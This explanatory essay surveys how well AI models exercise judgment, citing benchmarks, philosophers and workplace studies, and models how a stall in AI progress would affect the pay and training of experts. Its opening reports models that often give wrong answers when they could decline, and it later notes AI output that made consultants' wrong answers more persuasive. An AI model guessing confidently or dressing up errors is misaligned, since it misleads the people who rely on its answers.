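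Models now differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would, at a rate of 59%, give about 24 wrong answers and decline the other 16. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

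The wide range suggests that models guess often largely because of how developers train them. Recognizing what one doesn't know is part of judgment, and training seems to teach it well for questions of fact. But a grader can look up the answers to those questions, so the same training may not teach a model to identify when its strategic advice is a guess.

### What philosophers mean by judgment

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, in a curve that gets sharper the slower the bicycle is moving. Physicists can write the formula for this curve, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride.

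Polanyi's point explains why engineers struggled to get rules out of experts in the 1980s. It is a weaker objection to neural networks, which learn to recognise faces or grammatical sentences from examples without anyone stating a rule. They can pick up tacit knowledge that leaves a pattern in the data, but not knowledge that leaves no trace there, such as what the doctors noticed in the patients they sent for a scan.

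In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire skill. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor specified, while an expert hears the engine, sees the road and changes gear without consulting any rule. The brothers concluded that rule-based programs would never get past the early stages of skill. Neural networks also respond to whole situations without explicit rules, so their success partly supports the brothers' account of expertise but weakens their case against machines.

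Hubert Dreyfus later argued that a network would also have to share people's sense of which situations are alike. He thought this sense comes from having a body, needs and a place in a human community. A model may treat two contracts as similar because they share most of their wording, while a lawyer sees at once that one could bankrupt the client. This suggests that models should do worst where an unusual detail changes what matters, which researchers can test.

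Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation with symbols or data, which computers already do superbly. Judgment requires treating those data as possibly false claims about the real world, and being committed to getting that world right. If a hospital's records list a patient as dead and the patient walks in, a sensible doctor corrects the records.

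Part of Smith's account is about observable behaviour, such as whether a system checks its data and drops them when they conflict with the world. A system's commitment to the truth is harder to observe. A model could pass every behavioural test and Smith could still deny that it cared about the truth, so no benchmark can refute him. For the same reason, his account doesn't predict which tasks models will fail at. Someone who needs to know whether an AI system will give good advice next year will learn more from its behaviour than from Smith's account.

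### Learning from outcomes

All three accounts are strongest against a system that learns only from what people have said and done, but developers no longer train models that way. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards what works. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and Claude can't have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from experts, because none of them had one.

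In the headache example, developers could score the model on what was wrong with each patient instead of on what the doctor wrote. Its estimate for sudden pain would then rise from 18% to 27%, because it would count the bleeds the doctors missed. With enough such cases, it might read notes better than any of the doctors.

But developers need the outcomes for this, and the experts' decisions affect which outcomes end up in the records. Suppose the doctors ordered scans only for patients they suspected of having a bleed. The scans would confirm the 12 bleeds the doctors had already recognised. The other eight would stay listed as migraines unless the patients came back, and a model trained on these records would learn the same blind spot.

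A further problem with decisions in business or politics is that the records show only the results of the option chosen. A company that rejected a merger never learns how it would have gone. The reply from reinforcement learning is therefore convincing where results arrive quickly and for every option, but much less so elsewhere. Several tests from 2026 measured how models do in these harder cases.

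### METR's two judgment tasks

METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, but the AI work had improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These two results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the best designs now meet a minimum standard, but METR's researchers still wouldn't choose to use them. In that case, a count of useful designs would have been zero in both years, even though the designs had improved.

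The choice of judges also matters. METR's staff know which evaluations the organisation has already tried and what it needs next, so an experienced researcher from elsewhere might fail too. In a fairer comparison, outsiders would get the same instructions as the models, and METR's staff would rate all the designs without knowing who wrote them.

In METR's other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. A computer can't check such arguments the way it checks a proof, so human ratings have to serve as the standard. A model can therefore lose marks for reasoning badly or for disagreeing with the raters for a good reason.

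Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

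Experts often disagreed about which proposal was better. Before the discussions, other researchers shared a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time, barely above chance. On the 92 selected pairs, agreement rose to an estimated 77%. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

Even that score could be luck. If 19 people each answered 92 such questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them would reach 60% is about even. But Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more thinking time. Fable 5 improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, which makes luck less likely.

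Part of the gap may come from models' tendency to choose the proposal that sticks more closely to the question, which developers could train away. Models did this even though their instructions included a warning against it in the researchers' rubric. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which, together with its overall score, implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

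Newer models have not done better so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement.

The human standard also has weaknesses. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this kind of set-up gave people or models enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right.

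### Coming up with a good idea

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses later research as the standard. Six models read the literature of four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the paper compares with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models took up the fields' problems and general methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people went on to use.

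This standard could penalise originality, since a brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 would count as a miss. But in a separate review, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which makes originality a less likely explanation for the misses. Overall, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. One would expect this pattern if models imitate experts' writing better than they judge what will work.

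A model can also show poor judgment by criticising too little. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures whether models can separate sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' opinions as the reference. With ordinary instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3, now an old model, accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5% of the unsound ones. When told to be harsh, it rejected 56% of the unsound proposals but also about a quarter of the sound ones. The harsher instructions helped it tell the two apart, but much of the change was a general shift towards rejection.

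### What OpenAI delegates to its agents

Tests like these cover a few hours of artificial work, whereas OpenAI has data on its researchers' daily use of agents. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation.

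People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Research code was the largest category in January. By August, help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs had both grown considerably, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

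That share makes planning look less important than it is, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A researcher might spend a week on a one-page plan, and an agent might then produce a thousand pages of code and logs while carrying it out. By length, the plan would be 0.1% of the work. Agents could therefore influence many decisions before planning became a visible share of their output.

Over the six months before the report, agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded many of the tasks that depend most on judgment, so the success rates may overstate how well agents perform.

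The title of OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, refers to how unevenly agents perform. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers nevertheless spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A simple division between checkable work and judgment doesn't explain these results, because code is usually easier to test than a decision about whether a training run looks healthy. The gap may depend on how much an agent must know about OpenAI's own systems, or on what counts as finished. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple properties of tasks that would explain where models do well, but found little or no support for any of them, mainly because of limits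 in the data and the method. Developers can train a skill more easily when the work is easy to check, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will have the skill.

### Where the gap is closing

The best model has already overtaken the experts in one kind of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem, such as selecting pretraining data. The model describes an experiment, a separate AI agent programs and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Human experts had the same agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics chip. Because neither side wrote the code, the comparison depends on the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

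Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a score / computing time the model needed for it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3, a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. Its attempts cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

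The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. If both trends lasted another year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold and the relative scores 1.8-fold. Models are quickly learning to reach a good result with fewer experiments, but their results are improving much more slowly.

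Eight tasks is a small sample, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose results are quick and easy to verify. They also supplied the problems, so the model never had to decide whether one was worth solving. Still, choosing an informative experiment is part of a researcher's judgment, and two years ago models were far worse at it than experts.

A model that picks a bad experiment in TasteVal learns this within hours and can try something else, but to do well in TASTE it has to recognise the better of two ideas before anyone has tried either. The gap has closed fastest where judgment is corrected quickly, though METR's evaluation designs show some progress even without quick correction. At two hours per experiment, a 40-hour budget allows twenty rounds of trial and correction. A manager whose decisions take a year to show results would need twenty years for the same number,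 and conditions would change long before then.

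## What a stall would do to the value of expert work

Suppose models stopped improving at about their late-2026 level, when they were good at tasks whose results can be checked and weaker at tasks that need judgment. Anyone could buy a competent draft of most expert documents for a few dollars, but nobody could count on next year's model to fix the mistakes in it. Whether experts ended up richer or poorer would depend on which parts of their work the models had taken over, how much harm mistakes could do, and how many other people could do the remaining work.

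### When cheaper prediction raises the value of judgment

In *Prediction Machines*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and they argue that better prediction makes judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean working out what each possible outcome of a decision would be worth, a narrower sense than the one used so far. In their example, a forecast of rain is little use to people who don't know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

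*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018) uses the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. AI can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know what it loses by approving a fraudulent payment and by refusing an honest customer. If those losses are $200 and $20, it should refuse any payment with more than a 9% chance of fraud. If refused customers tend to close their accounts, so that a refusal costs $100, the threshold rises to 33%.

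In their formal model, someone chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the circumstances and takes time to work out. A perfect forecast of the circumstances is worthless by itself, because a person who doesn't know what the risky action would yield will stick with the safe one. But with a forecast, the person only has to think about the circumstances that will occur. This makes judgment worthwhile in decisions where it used to take too long, so prediction and judgment raise each other's value. The result reverses when judgment is already quick, because people would have thought through all the possibilities anyway and the forecast mostly saves them work.

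The kind of judgment matters too. The same economists' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes noticing hidden opportunities from noticing hidden costs. In an invented example, a new product would earn a company $10 million in a good market and lose $12 million in a bad one, and both markets are equally likely. Launching would lose $1 million on average, so the company doesn't launch. Now suppose an expert notices something that would change the profit in a good market by $16 million.

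| What the expert notices | Average value without a forecast | Average value with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden opportunity | $7 million | Nothing |
| A hidden cost | Nothing | $3 million |

Without a forecast, the company would lose money on average by launching, so it doesn't plan to launch, and learning of a hidden cost changes nothing. Learning of the opportunity turns the average loss into an average gain of $7 million, so the company launches. With a perfect forecast, the company launches in every good market, even if it hasn't heard about the opportunity. The hidden cost would turn a gain of $10 million into a loss of $6 million, so spotting it saves $6 million in the half of cases where the market is good.

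Easy prediction therefore favours people who can tell what is wrong with a promising plan over people who can see the promise in a doubtful one. An expert who is equally good at both becomes less valuable in this example. Agrawal and colleagues show that such an expert becomes more valuable only if the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, as it often is in medicine or engineering.

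Companies can also turn judgment into software. Once someone has decided what to do in a common situation, a machine can apply that decision every time. A machine can also handle the rarest situations, because nobody knows a better response to them than a standard rule. People keep the cases in between, which are common enough to predict but too unusual for anyone to have decided in advance what to do. The number of these cases could shrink even during a stall. Whenever an expert overrules a machine, the correction becomes training data, so a company could keep training a model on its experts' decisions even after the model's general capability had stopped improving. Agrawal and colleagues see three limits to this: rare events supply too few examples, privacy restricts access to some data, and workers may sabotage the training of their own replacements.

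Both papers assume that only people can exercise judgment. That was reasonable in 2018 but is too strong now that the best model outperforms experts at choosing experiments. The assumption fits a stall better than continued progress, because in a stall models would stay weak at judgment.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks to machines, and pay can rise in one and fall in the other. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by assuming that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment grows and pay falls.

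Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the simpler ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly the more expert ones, such as computing prices |
| Tasks that people kept | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
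| Workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million, then 1.11 million | 0.54 million, then 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07, then $18.17 | $14.30, then $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and scored a task as more expert if its description used more words that are rare in ordinary writing but closely tied to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Relative pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. When they consider only the automation of routine tasks, the result for pay is solid, but the result for employment is clear only after they exclude four occupations with extreme declines. They call their evidence illustrative rather than definitive, but say the framework applies equally well to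 AI.

If AI progress stalled, models would probably change the tax adviser's job much as computers changed the accounting clerk's. A model would find the relevant provisions, fill in the forms and draft the letters. The adviser would still have to notice when a client had asked the wrong question, and decide how far to push a doubtful claim. Advisers who are good at this could charge more for their time, while those who draft competently but advise poorly would no longer have enough to offer clients.

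Programmers who build software from a written specification are more like the inventory clerk. Their scarce skill was writing code that works, a checkable task. The remaining work is to say what the program should do, try it out and report what is wrong with it, and a nurse or a warehouse manager may do that better than a programmer. More people would then make software, at lower pay. Programmers who design large systems or answer for their security are more like the tax adviser, though they may have the same job title as the others. Counting how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do would miss this difference.

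The prediction that advisers' pay will rise depends on how much more tax advice people want. If each adviser can handle far more clients but few people want more advice, the number of advisers could fall and their pay might not rise. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this could also explain the decline in accounting clerks.

### What more intelligence can add to the economy

Experts' pay also depends on what happens in the rest of the economy, where displaced workers look for jobs. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers any work that people can do remotely. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, since someone has to be there. They combine the two parts like this:

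output = (τ × physical^ρ + (1 − τ) × intelligence^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets how important the physical part is. The key parameter, ρ, determines how easily intelligence can replace physical work. If ρ is below zero, each part needs the other. A better recipe helps a cook, for example, but someone still has to make the meal. If ρ is between zero and one, more intelligence can make up for a lack of physical work. The table keeps the physical part at 1 and increases only the intelligence part. Its middle column uses the baseline values, τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67.

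| Intelligence | Output if ρ = −0.67 | Output if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu use the term "intelligence saturation" for the levelling off in the middle column. It can happen even if the models keep improving, because output stops growing when physical work becomes the bottleneck.

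In the baseline simulation, as AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks, wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive, then fall because the movement of workers into physical jobs outweighs that gain. The fall is steeper when ρ is higher, meaning that customers more readily accept substitutes, such as a video course instead of a teacher. Adding more AI to tasks it already does, however, generally raises wages.

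Kording and Marinescu note that one can model a plateau in AI's abilities by capping the share of tasks it can do below 100%, though they don't simulate this. Their results suggest that the timing of a stall would matter a great deal. If the models stopped improving before the turning point, workers would keep most of the gain, and falling AI prices might add to it. If progress stopped well after it, many people would already have crowded into physical work. Nobody knows where the turning point is. Kording and Marinescu take the value of ρ from studies of labour and machinery in American factories, since no one has measured it for physical work and intelligence.

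The model also has a single wage for everyone and lets people change jobs freely. It doesn't distinguish an accountant who becomes a highly paid adviser from one who becomes a poorly paid carer, so it is more informative about the average worker than about any particular expert.

### What a check is worth

If models stalled, much of the work left to experts would be checking AI output. Suppose an expert charges $100 to handle a case. An AI draft costs $2, and the expert charges $30 to check it. Drafts are wrong 10% of the time and checks catch 80% of the errors, so the expert redoes 8% of cases from scratch, and 2% go out with an undetected error.

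| Average cost per case | If a missed error costs $1,000 | If a missed error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft | $2 | $2 |
| Expert's check | $30 | $30 |
| Redoing caught errors (8% × $100) | $8 | $8 |
| Missed errors (2%) | $20 | $100 |
| Total with AI | $60 | $140 |
| Expert does the whole case | $100 | $100 |

Using AI saves $40 a case when an error costs $1,000, but adds $40 a case when an error costs $5,000. The break-even point is an error cost of $3,000. If a missed error costs less than $475, a check isn't worth paying for, because it costs more than the errors it prevents. Agrawal and colleagues similarly conclude that, because human attention is limited, people do best to watch only the decisions where their judgment matters most and leave the others to the machine, including some they could have improved.

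The example assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. If experts are wrong in 1% of the cases they handle themselves, and each error costs $5,000, the average cost is $150 for the expert alone and $144 with AI, so using AI is cheaper again. The comparison therefore requires both the model's error rate and the expert's, which few professions measure.

Where checking does save money, the expert earns $38 per case instead of $100 and spends about 38% as much time on it. To keep the same number of experts busy, clients would have to bring 2.6 times as many cases. That is plausible for legal advice, which many people now go without because of the price, but less so for annual audits, which companies buy because the law requires them.

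Good checkers would be worth far more than average ones when errors are expensive. If an error costs $5,000, an expert who catches 95% of errors brings the cost per case down to $66.50. A client could pay this expert up to $63.50 for the check, more than twice the ordinary price, before doing the whole case by hand became cheaper. If an error costs $1,000, the better checker is worth only $13.50 extra.

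### Do opaque answers need experts?

The philosopher Eric Schliesser expects AI to make such people more valuable in general. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) builds on an idea from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque if the person who has to rely on its result can't, in the time available, follow the steps that led to it. Physicists have long used computer simulations that are opaque in this sense, and people are often opaque to one another too.

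Schliesser starts from an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI tools don't rate their own confidence accurately. When an answer comes without steps anyone can follow or a reliable confidence rating, a very skilled person has to check it. Checking gets harder as AI solves the easy problems, because people have done less work on questions related to the new answers. Machines could check other machines, but they would also be opaque and need maintenance. Demand for skilled checkers therefore grows as AI produces more answers.

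The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, eight months later, is a difficult case for this argument. Nobody has followed all 17 million lines of it, yet mathematicians accept it because several programs checked each line. The core of a proof checker is small enough for people to examine, so relying on it doesn't just replace one opaque machine with another. Experts still have to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. This check can matter, as when Lean confirmed only one of the infinitely many four-dimensional spaces that OpenAI had described, but a few experts can do it in a short time.

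In the $5,000 example, a program that caught 99% of errors for $1 and raised no false alarms would cut the average cost from $140 to about $18, and the expert would be paid only to redo the cases that failed. Opacity therefore makes experts more valuable only where no cheap test exists. A stalled model would be strongest on the tasks that have such tests, so most of the demand for expert checkers would come from work without them, such as legal strategy or diagnosis. A second AI model could check that work too, but it might miss the same errors as the first.

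Schliesser's argument also requires experts to notice errors, and an experiment at Boston Consulting Group gives reason to doubt that they will. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* compares how 758 of the firm's consultants performed with and without GPT-4, the best model available in mid-2023. About half of them worked on developing a new product, which involved 18 tasks that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced clearly better answers. The weaker consultants improved the most.

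The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but the correct answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders.

| Condition | Correct answers | Coherence of the argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts | 60% | 7.3 |

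AI made the consultants less accurate and more persuasive. Even their wrong answers were rated more coherent if they had used AI. The introduction to prompting apparently made their results worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The consultants were using AI to produce an answer, and someone whose only job is to look for errors might be more careful. But the consultants were well trained and familiar with this kind of problem, and most could solve it without AI. If misplaced trust cut the share of errors caught in the $1,000 example from 80% to 40%, the average cost with AI would rise from $60 to $96, and nearly all the saving would disappear.

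Clients would also struggle to identify good checkers, because a missed error may stay hidden for years and a well-written report looks the same with or without one. Firms could test their checkers by planting errors in some drafts. Without such tests, they might pay for confidence or reputation rather than skill. Schliesser doubts that experts will be the ones to profit from their increased value, since the companies that control the technology and the data may keep most of it.

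### What fixed models have done to performance at work

Most workplace experiments give people one AI system and don't improve it much during the study, so they offer a small preview of a stall. The best-known one, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little.

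Ni, Wang and colleagues (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026) found larger drawbacks for the top performers in an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company gave randomly chosen customer service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. These agents worked faster and got better ratings. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the agents were providing more pleasant service without solving more problems.

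The weakest agents improved most. The top fifth got lower ratings than similar agents without the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted routines that had been working well. If so, training or a different design might remove the harm, and it wouldn't be a lasting effect of a stall.

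An assistant that has learned from many customer support agents is most helpful to those who don't yet know what good agents do. It narrows the gap between average and excellent work, and probably makes it harder for the best to charge a premium. However, neither study shows that pay has changed. Customer support agents also answer mostly recurring questions, so experts in fields with more unusual cases may keep more of their advantage.

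Later research has moved on to professional work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of legal work in which the reasoning model o1-preview and a tool that looks up legal sources each improved the quality of most tasks. Effects across whole economies have been much smaller. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark found that AI chatbots saved workers about 2.8% of their hours, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Kording and Marinescu add that Danish firms' use of chatbots had no measurable effect on employment. These results are already old, because agents can now complete a good share of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. But they show that a model can do well in experiments without changing most people's working week.

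### Radiology since 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was no longer worth training radiologists. Radiology seemed ideal for automation because reading a scan is a prediction task, and hospitals have millions of old scans to train a model on.

Agrawal and colleagues used the forecast to separate prediction from judgment. A machine might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone then has to decide whether to take a tissue sample, weighing the risk of the procedure against the danger of missing a cancer. Better predictions should lead to fewer such procedures. But Agrawal and colleagues saw no guarantee that the radiologist would make that decision. The patient's own doctor could make it, or a new kind of specialist who combines the work of radiologists and pathologists.

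The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of analysing images, and expected radiologists to work with AI.

In Autor and Thompson's terms, reading images is one of several expert tasks in a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. As long as a doctor has to sign each report, AI can speed up the reading without letting less qualified people into the job. Demand for scans has also grown, which keeps radiologists busy even if each one works faster.

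Radiology is therefore a good example of how a profession can prosper alongside AI that does part of its work. It is weaker evidence about a stall at today's level, because the systems hospitals bought during most of this period were each built to detect a few specific problems, such as a bleed or a broken bone. A model that could write a reliable report on any scan would take over much more of the job.

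### What experts gain if the boundary stays put

The consultants had trouble because they couldn't tell in advance which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. If the model never changed, they could learn which ones. After a few hundred cases, a tax adviser would know that it was reliable on deadlines but left out certain treaties, and would check the treaties first. This knowledge would stay useful for years. If a new model with different weaknesses arrives every few months, some of what the adviser has learned becomes useless or misleading.

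A stall would also make licensing easier. When a system keeps changing, a regulator's tests are out of date by the time the regulator approves it. After a stall, the regulator could test one version, approve it for a list of uses, and require an expert's signature for everything else. Professional bodies could teach the same list and set exams on it.

Insurers need a record of past claims to price a risk. Measuring a 2% rate of missed errors to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 cases. A firm that handles 250 cases a month would need a year, and the AI developer may replace the model several times in that year. If the model stayed the same, many firms could pool their records, and an insurer could set a premium. In the example with a $5,000 error, the premium would have to cover an average loss of $100 per case. A checker with a proven catch rate of 95% would reduce that loss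 to $25, and could use the lower premium to show clients what the skill was worth.

Continued progress would reduce the demand for checking, for example if a better model got 1% of drafts wrong instead of 10% and other costs stayed the same.

| | Drafts wrong 10% of the time | Drafts wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs to check if a missed error costs less than | $475 | $3,850 |
| The expert should do the whole case if it costs more than | $3,000 | $33,600 |

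Each improvement of this kind moves experts towards rarer and more serious cases. Falling AI prices would have much less effect. Leaving aside missed errors, cutting the cost of the draft from $2 to 20 cents would lower the cost of a checked case only from $40 to $38.20, because nearly all of it is the expert's time. In a stall, the price of that time would therefore limit how cheap expert services could become.

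The boundary would still move somewhat, because companies would go on building automatic checks, collecting their experts' corrections and redesigning work around the model. But these changes tend to come one task at a time, so experts would have more warning than they would with the release of a much stronger general model.

### Who would still lose

Experts whose scarce skill was doing tasks with checkable results would not recover their old position. AI would stop improving in a stall, but it would still write working code for a few dollars. Experts who mainly handle low-stakes cases would not recover either, since clients who lose only a few hundred dollars from an error have no reason to pay for a check. Some of the best performers in routine services would also lose part of their premium as AI brought their colleagues closer to their level.

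New kinds of work would make up for some of this. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that didn't exist before 1970, and new work pays more because it requires expertise that few people have yet. A stall could create jobs in testing AI systems, investigating their failures and certifying the people who check them. But a programmer who has lost work to AI won't necessarily have the skills for these jobs, and the people who have them may already be doing well.

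Even in professions where pay rises, some people would lose. Tax advisers in the earlier example earn more partly because fewer people can do the remaining work, which shuts out those who could have done only the old job. Newcomers are especially exposed, because much of what firms hire junior staff to do is look things up and write first drafts.

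## How new experts would be trained if AI did the junior work

A first-year lawyer may spend weeks reading the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. After a few hundred, the lawyer knows what a normal clause looks like, so an odd one stands out. A senior partner then explains what is wrong with the lawyer's summary, and the lawyer learns in a later negotiation which odd clauses mattered. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that people who know legal doctrine develop legal judgment through tasks like this.

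A new nurse follows a checklist of vital signs and medication times, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it. Rousse and Scapini use this example in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026) to defend the Dreyfus brothers' account of skill, in which experts respond to whole situations without consulting rules. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this account underestimates analysis, and thinks experts rely on a large store of patterns to guide their search for an answer. On either account, people need to work through many cases and find out where they went wrong to become experts.

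### Why firms may stop paying for practice

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. Professional firms got around this by having juniors do useful work while they learned, as the economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, which covered the lawyer's salary.

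Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm $150,000 a year in pay and supervision, and does work worth $160,000. The training pays for itself even if the trainee leaves as soon as it ends. If AI can do half of that work for almost nothing, the trainee contributes only $80,000 a year, and five years of training cost the firm a net $350,000. To recover that money, the firm would have to keep the lawyer after training while paying less than a rival would.

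The trainee could in principle cover the loss, since expertise leads to higher pay later. But few young people have that kind of money, and it is hard to borrow because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) concludes that novices can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and AI makes that labour less valuable. In Ide's model, AI can also slow growth without reducing the number of junior jobs. If the best experts need fewer juniors, some novices learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills.

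A firm that cuts a training place saves money now, but much of the harm falls on other firms and on clients years later. Companies have long hired in-house lawyers trained by law firms. If every employer relied on others to do the training, there would soon be no newly trained lawyers to hire.

AI can also make training more profitable, because an expert who uses it well produces more. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the two effects with a single ratio:

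expertise leverage ratio = value of a trained expert's work with AI / value of AI's work alone

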